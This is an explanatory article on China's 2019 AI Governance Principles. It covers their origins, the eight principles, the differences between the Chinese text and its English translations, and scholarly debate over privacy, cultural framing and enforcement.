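# China's 2019 Governance Principles for a New Generation of Artificial Intelligence: "Develop Responsible AI"

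## Who wrote the principles, and why in 2019?

The Governance Principles for a New Generation of Artificial Intelligence ("the Principles") are a Chinese statement of how those who build and use artificial intelligence (AI) should behave. An expert committee under China's Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) issued them on 17 June 2019, with the subtitle "Develop Responsible Artificial Intelligence". The text has a preamble and eight paragraphs, and is well under a thousand words in English. The paragraphs cover, in order, harmony and friendliness; fairness and justice; inclusivity and sharing; privacy; security and controllability; shared responsibility; open collaboration; and agile governance, which means making rules quickly and revising them as the technology changes.

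The Chinese original, *新一代人工智能治理原则* (2019), by the National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Governance Expert Committee, is addressed to all "parties" connected with AI development. These include researchers, companies, users and, on a natural reading, government departments. The state newspaper China Daily published an official English version the same day, *Governance Principles for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2019), attributed to the National Governance Committee for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence. Both names refer to the same body, called "the Committee" below.

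### Legal status

The Principles are not legally binding. They set no penalties, name no enforcing agency and give no date of entry into force, and their usual verb is "should". The sixth principle tells developers and users to obey the law, which they already had to do.

China's National People's Congress and its Standing Committee pass laws, the State Council (the cabinet) issues administrative regulations, and ministries and agencies can issue departmental rules. All three bind companies and citizens, and officials can punish violations. The State Council and ministries also use policy documents, such as plans and notices, to set goals, assign tasks and funding, and direct the work of lower levels of government. These documents do not by themselves create duties for private firms. Expert principles rank lower still, as advice from people the government has chosen.

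MOST plans and funds scientific research. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates the internet and has led on the country's binding rules for algorithms and generative AI. The Principles came from MOST's side of government, but they lack the marks of a formal ministry document. They carry only the Committee's signature and a date, whereas the Ministry of Science and Technology (2019) used a numbered letter to the city government to back an AI pilot zone in Beijing that February.

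The principles are still closer to the state than a manifesto by professors would be. A government office created the Committee, and ministry staff joined its members in presenting the text. *China issues 8 principles for AI governance* (Liu, 2019) reports that the chairman, in an interview for the state broadcaster CGTN, said the government had "put tremendous attention to regulation and wrote these principles".

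### The 2017 plan and the Committee

The principles originate in the New Generation AI Development Plan ("the 2017 AI Plan"), which the State Council completed on 8 July 2017 and released on 20 July. China Justice Observer's *The Development Plan for the New-Generation Artificial Intelligence (2017)* (2017), an entry in a database of Chinese law, classes the plan as "government policy". Most of the plan is industrial strategy. It aims for the core AI industry to exceed 150 billion yuan by 2020 and a trillion by 2030, and for China to be the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030 (DigiChina, *Full Translation*, 2017).

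The plan sets goals for rules and ethics at each of its three stages. By 2020, China was to have initial ethical norms, policies and regulations in some areas. By 2025, it was to have a first system of AI laws and ethical norms and the capacity to assess and control AI security. The system of laws and norms was to be fuller by 2030. A separate section lists the work required: research on civil and criminal liability, a system for tracing and assigning responsibility, a code of conduct for people who design AI products, and active Chinese participation in global governance.

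By June 2019 the first of those deadlines was at most eighteen months away. The Committee did not mention the deadline, so its effect on the timing is an inference. The link to the plan itself has stronger evidence. According to the Committee's launch notice, it was created to strengthen research on the legal, ethical and social issues of AI and to promote global governance. The first reason repeats the plan's section on laws and ethics almost word for word, and the second follows that section closely.

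An office in MOST connects the two documents. The 2017 AI Plan required the ministry to host this office to advance the plan. According to CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, MOST set it up on 15 November 2017 at a meeting with representatives of 15 ministries and commissions. The same meeting created a Strategic Advisory Committee of 27 people, most of them academics, to advise on projects and on the industry's growth. A governance body followed more than a year later. The launch notice credits the office with creating it. Wu, Huang and Gong (2020) credit MOST in *Ethical Principles and Governance Technology Development of AI in China*, a survey whose second author sat on the Committee. Both accounts can be right, because the office belongs to the ministry.

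The month the Committee was established is less certain. Liu gives February 2019 but names no source for that date. New America's *Translation* (2019), an independent English version of the Principles by the DigiChina project, with an introduction, gives March and attributes its account to the Committee's chairman, so March is better supported. The promotion office held its annual work conference on 15 February, so officials may have decided on the Committee then and convened it in March, but neither account describes this.

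New America lists seven members. Xue Lan, the chairman, was dean of Schwarzman College at Tsinghua University. He is a public policy scholar with a doctorate from Carnegie Mellon, according to Schwarzman College's *Lan Xue*, and he already had a seat on the Strategic Advisory Committee. Three others came from universities: Li Renhan of Shanghai University, Huang Tiejun of Peking University and Gao Qiqi of the East China University of Political Science and Law. Zeng Yi worked at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Zhou Bowen came from the online retailer JD.com, and Yin Qi from Megvii, a company known for facial recognition. Nobody on the list came from the CAC or any other regulator, or from a consumer or civil-society group.

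Megvii also published its own principles, which MERICS (2023), a German institute for research on China, includes in a timeline of Chinese AI ethics texts. On 9 October 2019, less than four months after the Principles appeared, the US Commerce Department put Megvii on its Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology to the companies and organisations on it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019) gives as the reason that Megvii and 27 other Chinese entities had been "implicated in human rights violations and abuses" in China's campaign of repression, mass detention and high-technology surveillance against Uighurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang.

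### Drafting

The Committee had three or four months to write the Principles. In its notice, it called them its main task for the year and listed three steps: a call for suggestions online, repeated discussion among experts, and consultation with various parties. Technology Times reported that Zhang Xu, a deputy director in MOST's strategic planning department, described the same steps at the launch and said the text had gained consensus during the process.

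Outsiders can check little of this. Neither the notice nor Zhang's account, as reported, gives the number of suggestions, names any party the Committee consulted, or identifies a passage that changed as a result. The only contributor known by name is Kai-Fu Lee, the investor and AI scientist, who according to New America reportedly sent written recommendations to the Committee's first meeting. Otherwise, the only sources for the claim of consensus are the drafters and their ministry.

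The ministry and business had both raised AI ethics before the principles came out. On 8 March, during the annual session of the legislature, the science minister Wang Zhigang told reporters that China would widen international cooperation on AI research and on the technology's social and ethical problems (Chinese Academy of Sciences, 2019). That same week Li Yanhong, the head of the search company Baidu, submitted a proposal on AI ethics to the national political advisory body. *Tech suggestions and proposals from the 2019 two sessions* (Zhang Jie, 2019) describes this proposal and two others on AI. In May Wang announced that the Committee was drafting principles, so observers had been expecting the text for some weeks when it came out.

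### Two earlier texts from the same spring

Two other Chinese bodies published AI principles first. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute, released the *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* (2019) on 25 May by its own account, or 28 May according to New America. Zeng Yi, the Committee member, led the drafting, and the endorsers included Tsinghua University, Peking University and two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The document has fifteen principles: seven for research and development, three for use and five for governance. It looks further ahead than most such texts, as it calls for continuing research on the risks of artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, warns against a "malicious AI race", and urges caution about applications that could have a huge effect on employment.

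The Beijing text had lower standing than its list of endorsers might suggest. TechNode's *Beijing AI principles* (2019) pointed out that the State Council had neither written nor endorsed it, but added that MOST backs the academy and had very likely approved publication. If so, MOST backed two sets of AI principles, both of which Zeng helped write, within about three weeks. The Beijing text reads as an appeal by researchers to one another and to colleagues abroad, while the Committee's text has a wider audience and a national label.

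The second document, a draft Joint Pledge on self-discipline, came from industry. The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance published it on 31 May and invited comments until 30 June. The alliance had more than 250 regular members, and Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei were among its 29 vice-chairs. New America's *Translation* (2019) of the draft calls the alliance apparently "pseudo-official", because an academy under a different ministry, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, had led the group that founded it.

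The Pledge was meant to be signed, and its eighteen articles are closer to a company's work than anything in the Principles. Signatories would make sure that humans can supervise a system and promptly take control of it. They would also review projects against ethical standards and help write technical standards that others could use to measure principles such as controllability and fairness. The draft encourages new forms of insurance to spread the cost of harm. It was not yet binding, and it was unclear whether all the alliance's members would sign a final version. But a company that signed would have made a promise of its own, which nobody is asked to do under the Principles.

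### Reasons given at the launch

Xue Lan's main explanation was that the Principles would coordinate the development of AI with its governance and keep the technology secure, controllable and reliable. *Principles set to regulate AI research, applications* (Zhang Zhihao, 2019), in China Daily, reports the more specific issues he listed, which were data privacy, machine ethics, safety and the misuse of AI. His example of misinformation was "deepfake" videos, footage manipulated by AI. Deepfakes were topical, since the US Congress had held its first hearing on them the week before.

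Zeng Yi spoke more about the international context. By his count, some 40 countries and international organisations had already published AI guidelines, and he said it was "crucial for China to be a part of the conversation". He also claimed that China's position was distinctive, telling CGTN that many companies were pursuing human-centric AI whereas China wanted to promote harmony between humans and ecology. That was hardly a settled view within China, since the first article of the industry alliance's draft, seventeen days older, commits its signatories to "the principle of human-centeredness".

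Concern about foreign opinion also appeared in Chinese-language media, not only in China Daily and CGTN, state outlets that write for foreigners and would be expected to emphasize the international motive. A commentary on Huanqiu (2019), a state-run news site, cited the European Union's April 2019 AI ethics guidelines as an example and complained that China's lack of clear governance was starting to raise doubts abroad. The writer considered some of these doubts misunderstandings, but argued that China could answer them only if it had a system of rules in line with international norms. The writer also attributed much of the success of China's internet industry to developing first and governing later, and argued that this approach would not work for AI.

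Li Renhan, another Committee member, wanted timely rules that were not too heavy. He told China Daily that AI was less "uncontrollable or mystical" than some people thought, and that supervision should steer it while leaving "room for exploration and growth". The drafters left fairly open how any of this would be put into practice in laboratories and companies. Zeng called for more education, because many AI engineers have no training in judging the long-term social effects of what they build, and he expected the new AI pilot zones in Beijing and Shanghai to produce more concrete measures. By the end of October there were six such zones. Huanqiu's *2019北京智源大会在京开幕 中外学术大咖共话人工智能研究前沿* (2019) reported a speech that month in which Li Meng, a vice-minister at MOST, listed the zones, fifteen national AI platforms and the Principles as steps in carrying out the 2017 AI Plan. The speech described the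 Principles as making known China's "basic attitude" towards responsible AI.

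## What do the eight principles say, and where do the translations differ?

Most sentences in the Principles give a direction for AI as a whole without specifying who should act. The grammatical subject of the first five principles is AI, AI development or AI systems. The seventh and eighth have no subject, which Chinese grammar allows. Only the sixth, on shared responsibility, begins with people, namely developers, users and other parties. The preamble applies all eight principles to everyone connected with AI development, so a small software company is in theory as responsible for narrowing regional disparities as a ministry is. AGORA's *Governance Principles for a New Generation of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), an entry in a database of AI policies, calls the principles "aspirational". That fits most of them, though the Committee also included some duties and one prohibition.

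The Committee took its opening lines from the State Council's 2017 AI Plan. The plan listed five new features of AI: deep learning, cross-domain integration, human-machine collaboration, open collective intelligence and autonomous control. The Committee kept the middle three. The plan also said that AI would profoundly change human life and the world, and the Committee kept this clause but described the change as already under way.

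### The eight principles in order

Under the first principle, harmony and friendliness, AI development should aim to increase the common well-being of humanity. It should also conform to human values and ethics, promote harmony between people and machines, and serve the progress of civilisation. It must keep society secure and respect people's rights and interests. The Committee calls for avoiding misuse, which can be accidental, and prohibiting abuse and malicious use. The word "prohibit" (*jinzhi*) occurs nowhere else in the Chinese text, and the Committee does not say who should impose the ban or what counts as abuse. The principle does not mention the harmony between humans and ecology that Zeng Yi described to Liu. The ecological aims are in the preamble and the third principle.

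The second principle, fairness and justice, says that AI development should protect the rights and interests of stakeholders and promote equal opportunity. Better technology and management should eliminate bias and discrimination in data acquisition, algorithm design, technology development, and product development and application. The Committee does not define fairness. A bank trying to comply could aim to approve loans at the same rate for every group or to make mistakes at the same rate for every group, but it often cannot do both. The Committee also does not name any groups, whereas the industry alliance's draft pledge, in New America's translation, lists race, gender, nationality, age and religious belief.

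Inclusivity and sharing, the third, covers much more than its title suggests. The Committee wants AI to promote four kinds of development:

- green development, which means protecting the environment and saving resources;
- coordinated development, which means upgrading industries and narrowing the gaps between regions;
- inclusive development, through AI education, help for disadvantaged groups to adapt, and efforts to close the digital divide;
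- shared development, which means avoiding monopolies over data and platforms and encouraging open, orderly competition.

Green, coordinated and shared development are three of the five "development concepts" that the Communist Party adopted in 2015, which probably explains why energy use and competition policy appear under one heading. All four clauses set goals, most of them for governments to pursue. The clause on monopolies bears most directly on large technology companies, but its verb is "avoid", and the Committee gives no test for when a company's hold on data becomes a monopoly.

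The fourth principle, respect for privacy, includes control over one's own data. People should have full rights to know and to choose, and the collection, storage, processing and use of personal information should each have boundaries and rules. The Committee also calls for better ways for people to authorise the use of their data and withdraw that authorisation, but it doesn't specify whether withdrawal would require a company to delete the data or retrain a model already trained on them. The principle opposes theft, tampering, leaks and other illegal collection or use of personal information, and relies on other laws to define what is illegal. *China's AI Principles Have Met With Initial Success, National Committee's Head Says* (Dou, 2020) reports that a year later Xue Lan thought companies needed to be more proactive, especially about user privacy.

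The fifth principle, secure/safe and controllable, is the most technical. AI systems should become steadily more transparent, explainable, reliable and controllable, and should "gradually" become auditable, supervisable, traceable and trustworthy. A system is auditable if someone can examine how it works and how its owner runs it, and traceable if investigators can reconstruct which data, software and decisions led to a result. Both require records. The Committee also wants systems that are robust and resist interference, and a capacity to assess and control AI's security and safety. It sets no dates for these goals and does not specify who should be able to control a system, or how, whereas the industry alliance's draft requires human takeover.

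The sixth principle, shared responsibility, comes closest to a list of duties. Developers, users and others should have a strong sense of social responsibility and strictly obey laws, ethics and standards. Those who apply AI should respect people's right to know and inform them of possible risks and effects. Everyone should guard against illegal uses of AI. The Committee also calls for an accountability mechanism that makes clear what developers, users and *shouyongzhe* are each responsible for. *Shouyongzhe* roughly means the people who benefit from a system or have it used on them, such as patients or borrowers, and it is unclear what responsibility they should bear.

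The seventh principle, open collaboration, encourages exchange across disciplines, regions and borders, and coordination among governments, companies, universities, social organisations and the public. "Open" refers to this cooperation, and the paragraph does not mention open-source software. The aim is an international AI governance framework with broadly supported standards and norms. The Committee's condition is full respect for each country's own principles and practices of AI governance. A government could invoke that condition against foreign criticism of how it regulates or uses AI. The Committee does not explain what should happen when national practices conflict.

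Under the eighth principle, agile governance, those who govern AI should respect the way the technology develops, promote innovation and orderly growth, and promptly find and resolve risks. They should also keep improving their technical tools and management, and apply the Principles to a product or service from design to retirement. These are working methods for regulators and companies, with no schedule for review or trigger for new rules. The principle ends with a sentence on more advanced AI.

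### Why *anquan* becomes "secure/safe"

The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation of a 2025 Chinese standard for generative AI, explains in a note that safety concerns accidents and unforeseen problems, while security concerns deliberate abuse or sabotage. Translators usually have to choose one word, and their choices differ. The standard's Chinese drafters used "security" in their own English title, but CSET's translators mostly used "safety" because they judged that the standard was mainly about accidents.

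English versions of the Principles were just as divided between "safety" and "security". The official English version has "Safety and Controllability", while Technology Times listed "security and controllability". China Economic Review's *China issues AI governance principles*, which credits the state news agency Xinhua, uses "secure". The DigiChina translators used "secure/safe" in the heading and "safety/security" in the body, but only "security" at the end of the paragraph.

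Translating *anquan* only as "safety" leaves out protection against attackers and the security of the state. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing*, points out that the word can cover anything from extreme risks to the cybersecurity of models and the control of politically sensitive content. For years, senior Party leaders had asked for AI that was "safe/secure, reliable and controllable", and Sheehan reads the context as pointing to national security and sovereign control more than to the technical safety of systems. The preamble of the Principles uses the same three adjectives.

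China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) shows that "safety" in practice can include political censorship, which few English readers would expect. The 2025 standard lists 31 main risks that developers must guard against, starting with violations of "core socialist values".

"Security" alone has the opposite fault, since it leaves out a medical system that gives bad advice without any attacker. Most of the fifth principle concerns technical qualities such as reliability and explainability, so "safety" is a fair translation of much of the paragraph. But the Committee left the word undefined, and a standard from 2025 cannot settle what the Committee meant in 2019, so the clumsy "secure/safe" is the more careful choice. In English, the *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* avoid the problem by using "security" for data, "safety and security" for the AI system, and "safety"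 for its surroundings.

### The Chinese text and the two English versions

Sun Yat-sen University hosts a copy of the Chinese text with the Committee's release note. The Chinese column below is a translation of that copy, as literal as possible. The table leaves out differences in style.

| Passage | Chinese text | DigiChina translation | Official English version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preamble | economic, social and ecological sustainable development | same | adds the UN sustainable development goals |
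| 1 | respect humanity's rights and interests (*renlei quanyi*) | "human rights" | "human rights" |
| 1 | prohibit abuse and malicious use | same | "prevent" them "by all means" |
| 3 | open and orderly competition | same | "open and fair competition" |
| 4 | oppose theft and leaks of personal information | "combat" | "strictly prohibited" |
| 5 | gradually become auditable and traceable | same | "easier to audit", "more traceable" |
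| 6 | guard against illegal uses | "prevent" | "strictly prohibited" |
| 7 | respect each country's AI governance | same | respect each country's AI development |
| 7 | an international framework, standards and norms | same | framework only |
| 8 | promptly find and resolve risks | omits "promptly" | "in a timely manner"; adds "adaptive and inclusive" |
| 8 | beneficial to humanity | "beneficial to society" | "beneficial for human society" |

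The most politically significant change is that both English versions use "human rights" where the Chinese uses *quanyi*. *Quanyi* combines the words for rights and interests, and Chinese laws use it for consumers and shareholders, among others. The usual term for human rights is *renquan*. Both sets of translators knew the difference, because in the next principle they translate *quanyi* as the "rights and interests" of stakeholders.

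China's foreign ministry reused the clause in its *Global AI Governance Initiative* of October 2023. The Initiative's Chinese text has the same words about social security and *renlei quanyi*, which the official English version translates as "the rights and interests of humanity". Anyone who cites the Principles as a commitment to human rights is therefore relying on the English version of the Principles. That version has some authority because it is official and carries the Committee's name, but the Chinese commitment is broader and vaguer.

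A smaller problem in the same sentence is the official English phrase "ensuring social security", which sounds like a reference to pensions and benefits. The Chinese term, *shehui anquan*, means the security of society, and DigiChina translates it as "societal security".

The official English version also puts the prohibitions in the wrong places. It changes the only prohibition in the Chinese text, on abuse and malicious use, into a call for prevention. It then adds strict prohibitions to the privacy and responsibility principles, where the Chinese verbs are "oppose" and "guard against". The foreign ministry's 2023 English again stays closer to the Chinese, using "oppose" in an almost identical clause on personal information. The DigiChina translation has a different problem in the privacy principle. It presents consent and withdrawal mechanisms as a way "to combat" theft and leaks, but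 in the Chinese text these are separate demands.

Several changes make the official English version sound more familiar abroad. It adds references to the UN goals and multi-stakeholder governance, and it replaces both uses of "orderly" (*youxu*), so that orderly competition becomes fair competition and orderly development becomes healthy development. "Orderly" suggests that someone, presumably the state, keeps order, while "fair" suggests equal treatment of competitors. In the seventh principle, the English version replaces respect for each country's AI governance, which would include its rules on surveillance and censorship, with respect for its AI development.

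Some of the changes look like carelessness rather than a deliberate softening for foreigners. For instance, "juggling" personal information is a mistranslation of "tampering with" it. The missing "standards and norms" could also be carelessness, because the translators included the same Chinese phrase in the sixth principle. The Institute of Automation, Chinese Academy of Sciences (2019), where Zeng Yi works, reposted the English version without changing either passage.

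The DigiChina translation is the better of the two for close reading, but it omits "promptly" from agile governance, the only word in that paragraph about speed. At the very end, both English versions say "society" where the Chinese says "humanity". The translators may not have introduced this difference. The two versions disagree so often that their agreement here suggests a second Chinese wording was in circulation.

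### The sentence on more advanced AI

The eighth principle ends by calling for continued efforts to research and anticipate the risks of "more advanced" future AI, so that AI always develops in a beneficial direction. "More advanced" has no fixed meaning. In 2019 it could have referred to the chatbots that arrived three years later, or to machines that outperform people at everything.

The long-term planning clause in the Beijing principles is more specific, naming augmented intelligence, artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do any intellectual task a person can) and superintelligence, which would far exceed human abilities. Otherwise the two passages have the same structure, first calling for continuous research on potential risks and then stating the aim that AI will always be beneficial. They probably share an origin, since Zeng contributed to both texts. Outsiders cannot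 tell whether the Committee considered the specific terms and dropped them.

The Committee calls for such research directly, so its wording is stronger in this respect than the Beijing text, in which the research "should be encouraged" and strategic designs "should be considered". But the Committee does not assign the work to anyone or specify what should happen if researchers find a serious danger.

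Zeng treated the sentence as important. He told reporters that the Principles were also about the long-term development of AI, and in a broadcast transcript posted by the Institute of Automation he called for "strategic research to predict the future". He returned to the subject in an interview in China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), which covers why safety should be the top priority. These statements are good evidence of Zeng's views but weaker evidence of what the other six members think.

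Sheehan dates the first hint of concern in Chinese policy about the safety of the most advanced AI to September 2021, when the Committee's Ethical Norms called for AI to remain under human control. The 2019 sentence could count as an earlier hint, but only if its "potential risks" include loss of control, which the Committee did not mention. A Chinese framework from September 2025 does name that risk. It also suggests "circuit breakers" for extreme situations, according to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025).

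### An example: facial recognition in shops

Suppose a supermarket chain installs cameras that recognise regular customers and compare every face with a list of suspected shoplifters.

Under the fairness principle, the chain should check whether the system misidentifies some groups more often than others, and correct any disparity in both the data and the shops. The privacy principle requires it to tell shoppers about the cameras, give them a choice, limit what it stores and let them withdraw their consent. To make the system traceable, the chain would need to log each match so that someone can later reconstruct why a guard stopped a customer. It should also test whether a printed photograph or bad lighting fools the cameras. Shared responsibility means warning shoppers that false matches happen and agreeing with the supplier on who is responsible for them. Because the Principles apply to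 the whole life of a product, the chain should repeat its checks after installation.

The right to choose is difficult to apply here, because a camera has to scan a face before it can tell whether that person has agreed. The chain could argue that customers choose when they walk past a sign at the door, a customer could reply that a real choice requires an entrance without cameras, and both could cite the same words in support. A practical answer for regular customers is to enrol only those who sign up, although the cameras would still scan everyone else. Consent hardly makes sense for the list of suspects, because a shoplifter would refuse. The 2021 Ethical Norms gave people an explicit right to decline an AI service or leave it at any time, but that does not settle the case of the suspect.

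The Committee's privacy principle does not require the chain to show that it needs facial recognition, and it does not mention children. The industry alliance's draft allows companies to collect personal information only where this is legal, legitimate and necessary, and asks for stronger protection of minors. The chain would still have to obey the Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, which required necessity and consent, so the sixth principle relies on binding law on this point.

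The police might also ask for the recordings. The first principle requires AI development to both ensure the security of society and respect people's rights and interests, and the fourth protects privacy, but the Committee does not rank these aims. A manager could therefore claim to follow the Principles whether they handed over everything or insisted on a formal order.

The Committee also sets no maximum error rate. If a guard detains the wrong person, the chain, the software supplier and the guard may each blame the others. The sixth principle calls for a mechanism to settle who is responsible but does not create one. The customer would have to seek a remedy under ordinary law.

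## How have the principles been interpreted and criticised?

Scholars disagree about whether the Principles express a distinctly Chinese ethics, whether the privacy paragraph applies to the government, and whether a text that nobody enforces can change anything. A separate debate concerns agile governance, which Xue Lan, the Committee's chairman, has continued to develop.

### Is there a distinct Chinese ethics in the text?

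In *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science*, Fung and Etienne (2021) compare the Principles with the European Union's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, which an expert group appointed by the European Commission published in April 2019. Like the Principles, the European guidelines are voluntary. They set seven requirements: human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental well-being; and accountability.

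Fung and Etienne accept that the two lists look alike, but think their aims differ. In their view, the European guidelines protect individuals against specific harms because they grew out of Europe's experience of totalitarianism and the Enlightenment, which sought to free individuals from the power of the king and the state. The Chinese principles come from a Confucian tradition in which virtuous rulers guide society towards harmony, so they steer developers towards the good of the community. As a result, Fung and Etienne argue, the European guidelines work by prohibition, setting conditions that an AI system must meet, while the Chinese principles work by promotion, describing an ideal to approach gradually.

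Much of the evidence for the second contrast is wording, and some of that wording comes from the translation. Fung and Etienne set the European demand that AI "must be fair" against a Chinese request to eliminate prejudice and discrimination "as much as possible". They took that phrase from the Committee's official English version, but it has no counterpart in the Chinese text or in New America's translation. The European guidelines do hedge on this point, since developers are expected to remove discriminatory bias at the data collection stage "where possible".

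Fung and Etienne cite the word "vigilance" as a trace of virtue ethics, which focuses on character rather than rules, but the English translators added that word to the eighth principle. Their other example, "self-discipline", is in the Chinese text.

Their point about transparency is better supported, since the Chinese text does ask developers to "continuously improve" it. They also call the word "promote" omnipresent. The Chinese verb *cujin* appears seven times in the first three principles, but never in the paragraphs on privacy, security and responsibility, where the Committee writes about setting boundaries and strictly obeying the law. So the text does have a promotional style, but mainly in the passages on broad social goals such as equal opportunity and green development.

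Fung and Etienne also claim that the Chinese approach to AI ethics focuses on what AI is doing now and leaves aside what it might become. That is hard to reconcile with the last sentence of the eighth principle, which calls for continued research into the risks of more advanced AI. They may be right that the Chinese public has little interest in discussing existential risk, but the drafters were interested enough to include the subject in a very short document.

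The surveys that Fung and Etienne cite further weaken their cultural explanation, which links Chinese optimism about AI to a Confucian trust in government. In a 2020 Pew Research Center survey, 67% of people in India, which has no Confucian tradition, saw AI as good for society, compared with 72% in Singapore and 66% in Taiwan. Japan does have a Confucian tradition, but Fung and Etienne describe its public as fairly optimistic about AI despite having little trust in the government.

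Xue Lan has offered a tentative explanation for the same attitudes that does not rely on Confucianism. In an interview with People's Daily, translated by Pekingnology (2026), he said that Europe and the United States went through the earlier industrial revolutions first-hand and remember how painful the adjustment was, whereas those technologies were already mature when they reached China.

Fung and Etienne report two studies by other researchers that found AI principles around the world are converging. In 2019, Jobin and colleagues sorted 84 documents into eleven clusters of principles. A year later, Fjeld and colleagues found eight themes across 36 influential texts and thought these themes might form a "normative core". Fung and Etienne reply that people can agree on a word and still mean different things by it. Their objection is fair because such counts compare vocabulary.

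The texts might also agree for less flattering reasons. Daly, Hagendorff and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics*, repeat Hagendorff's observation that the most common principles are often those easiest to express mathematically. Copying is another possibility. MERICS's *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives* (2021) takes the close resemblance between parts of the Principles and the EU guidelines as a sign that Chinese researchers were already drawing on European work.

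The part of Fung and Etienne's contrast that holds up is mostly about what an individual can do. The European guidelines require human oversight and tie transparency to people's ability to contest a decision and seek redress. The Chinese principles call for accountability and give people a right to know about risks, but they offer no way to challenge a system's decision. Fung and Etienne also note that the European text names groups such as women, ethnic minorities and disabled people, while the Committee writes about industries and regions. This difference is weaker evidence of a national ethics, because the Chinese industry alliance's draft pledge from the same spring did list protected groups.

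Confucian philosophy may explain the missing right to challenge, but a simpler explanation is that the drafters worked for a one-party state that does not encourage citizens to contest official decisions. MERICS also reads the text politically, taking "societal security" to mean stability as the Communist Party defines it. It suggests that "human-machine harmony" may hint at preparing the public for more monitoring, though that is a lot to draw from one phrase. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in China and the European Union* (Roberts, Cowls and colleagues, 2021) compares whole strategies, where the difference between the two is easier to see than in the wording of their principles. It finds that China puts innovation first, with a more recent emphasis on "common prosperity", while the EU concentrates on protecting fundamental rights.

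### Does the privacy principle bind the state?

Fung and Etienne write that the Chinese privacy guidelines target only private companies and "potential malicious agents", while the state keeps full access to personal data. They say Chinese citizens readily accept this, and compare it to how Chinese parents routinely see their children's personal information to protect them.

The Committee addressed the whole text to all parties connected with AI development, so the privacy principle is not limited to companies. But the principle's last sentence opposes only *illegal* collection and use of personal information, so the police can gather any data the law allows without violating that sentence. Fung and Etienne are therefore wrong about whom the principle addresses, but nearly right about how little it would restrain an official.

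Their claim about public acceptance is doubtful. MERICS cites a 2019 survey in which over 70% of respondents worried about privacy violations from facial recognition, and public criticism of the apps that tracked people's health and location during the Covid-19 pandemic. In 2019 a man sued a wildlife park in Hangzhou for introducing facial recognition at its entrance, and he won. These examples show that people care about their data, but much of the anger was directed at businesses, so it is not evidence of what people think of police databases.

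Roberts, Cowls and colleagues (2020), in *The Chinese approach to artificial intelligence*, focus on institutions. Chinese data rules at the time had wide exemptions for security, health and "significant public interests". EU data protection law also has a poorly defined public-interest clause. The crucial difference, they argue, is that European courts can interpret such a clause and review the legislation behind it, whereas Chinese courts are subordinate to the legislature and in practice to the Party. They conclude that China protects people as consumers but leaves the government free to collect data whenever it finds this useful.

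One of their examples shows how hard it is to separate companies from the state. Under agreements with local governments, 130 companies, including the Tencent-backed health company WeDoctor, offered free medical check-ups to people in the countryside. The test results were automatically linked to a personal identification number and uploaded to WeDoctor's cloud without the patients' consent, and WeDoctor used them to train its AI products. A privacy rule that covered only companies would not apply to the officials who made the arrangement possible.

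Roberts and colleagues thought it unlikely that China would soon introduce legal protections against government intrusion. The legislature partly proved them wrong a year later with the Personal Information Protection Law, which came into force on 1 November 2021 and has a section on state bodies. An agency may handle personal information only within its legal powers and as far as its statutory duties require. It must normally tell people what it is doing and must store the data in mainland China.

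The exemptions are large. An agency does not need consent to process personal information when its statutory duties require the processing. It also does not have to notify people if the law requires secrecy or if notice would impede its work. Where other laws govern personal information in official statistics and archives, those laws apply instead. Cameras that identify people in public places must have a public-security purpose and a clear sign. Police could therefore use facial recognition on a shopping street without asking passers-by for consent.

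Penalties are also lighter for state agencies than for companies. If an agency fails to meet its duties under the law, a higher body or the data regulator orders it to correct the problem, and the officials responsible can face disciplinary action. A company that commits a serious violation can be fined up to 50 million yuan or 5% of its annual turnover.

Based on the draft, MERICS had predicted that the law would apply to government bodies but hardly limit their surveillance, since they could always appeal to national security or the public interest. Unlike the Principles, the final law gives citizens a legal standard that an agency can violate. But the weakness that Roberts and colleagues identified remains, because no court independent of the Party decides what an agency's duties "require".

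### Do principles matter if nobody enforces them?

Daly and colleagues published their survey on 28 June 2019, eleven days after the Principles appeared. They observed that China's AI principles had no legal force, and that the same was true of almost all the other documents they examined from Europe, India, China, the United States and Australia. The exception they mention is an American presidential order, which mainly instructs government agencies.

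Daly and colleagues worry about "ethics washing", in which governments and companies publish principles for show and carry on as before. They suggest asking whether principles will enter law, business and technical practice, how anyone will assess this, and what happens if they don't. The Committee does not answer the last two questions in its text. Daly and colleagues also find it odd that an Australian draft lists obeying the law as an ethical principle. The Committee does the same in its sixth principle.

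MERICS agrees that the gap between principle and practice exists everywhere, but considers it "particularly pronounced" in China. Megvii, for example, had an executive on the Committee, adopted its own principles and set up an ethics committee with a whistleblowing procedure. However, one foreign expert whom Megvii listed as a member of its ethics committee says he never joined. MERICS also names Megvii among the companies associated with software for tracking ethnic minorities. It attributes such behaviour to companies' incentives to stay on good terms with the government, which supports them through its policies and is often a major customer. A company that turned down a police contract on ethical grounds would risk losing both government support and government business.

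Megvii's case shows that enforcement would solve only part of the problem. A regulator with real powers could force a bank to fix a discriminatory lending model, but it could do little about surveillance in Xinjiang, because the state would be both enforcing the rules and running the surveillance. According to MERICS, the leadership sees no contradiction in this because it ranks security and stability above privacy and individual rights. Turning the Principles into law would not by itself change those priorities.

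The drafters wanted guidance to come before legislation. Zhang reports that experts expected the Principles to serve as a framework for scientists and lawmakers, which suggests that they saw the text as preparation for later rules. Li Renhan wanted AI specialists to work with legislators and entrepreneurs on those rules. A good argument for this order is that in 2019 nobody knew which uses of AI would cause the most trouble, so a detailed law might have regulated the wrong ones. Fung and Etienne expected the government to delay broad regulation until AI was in wide use and had done serious harm in particular areas.

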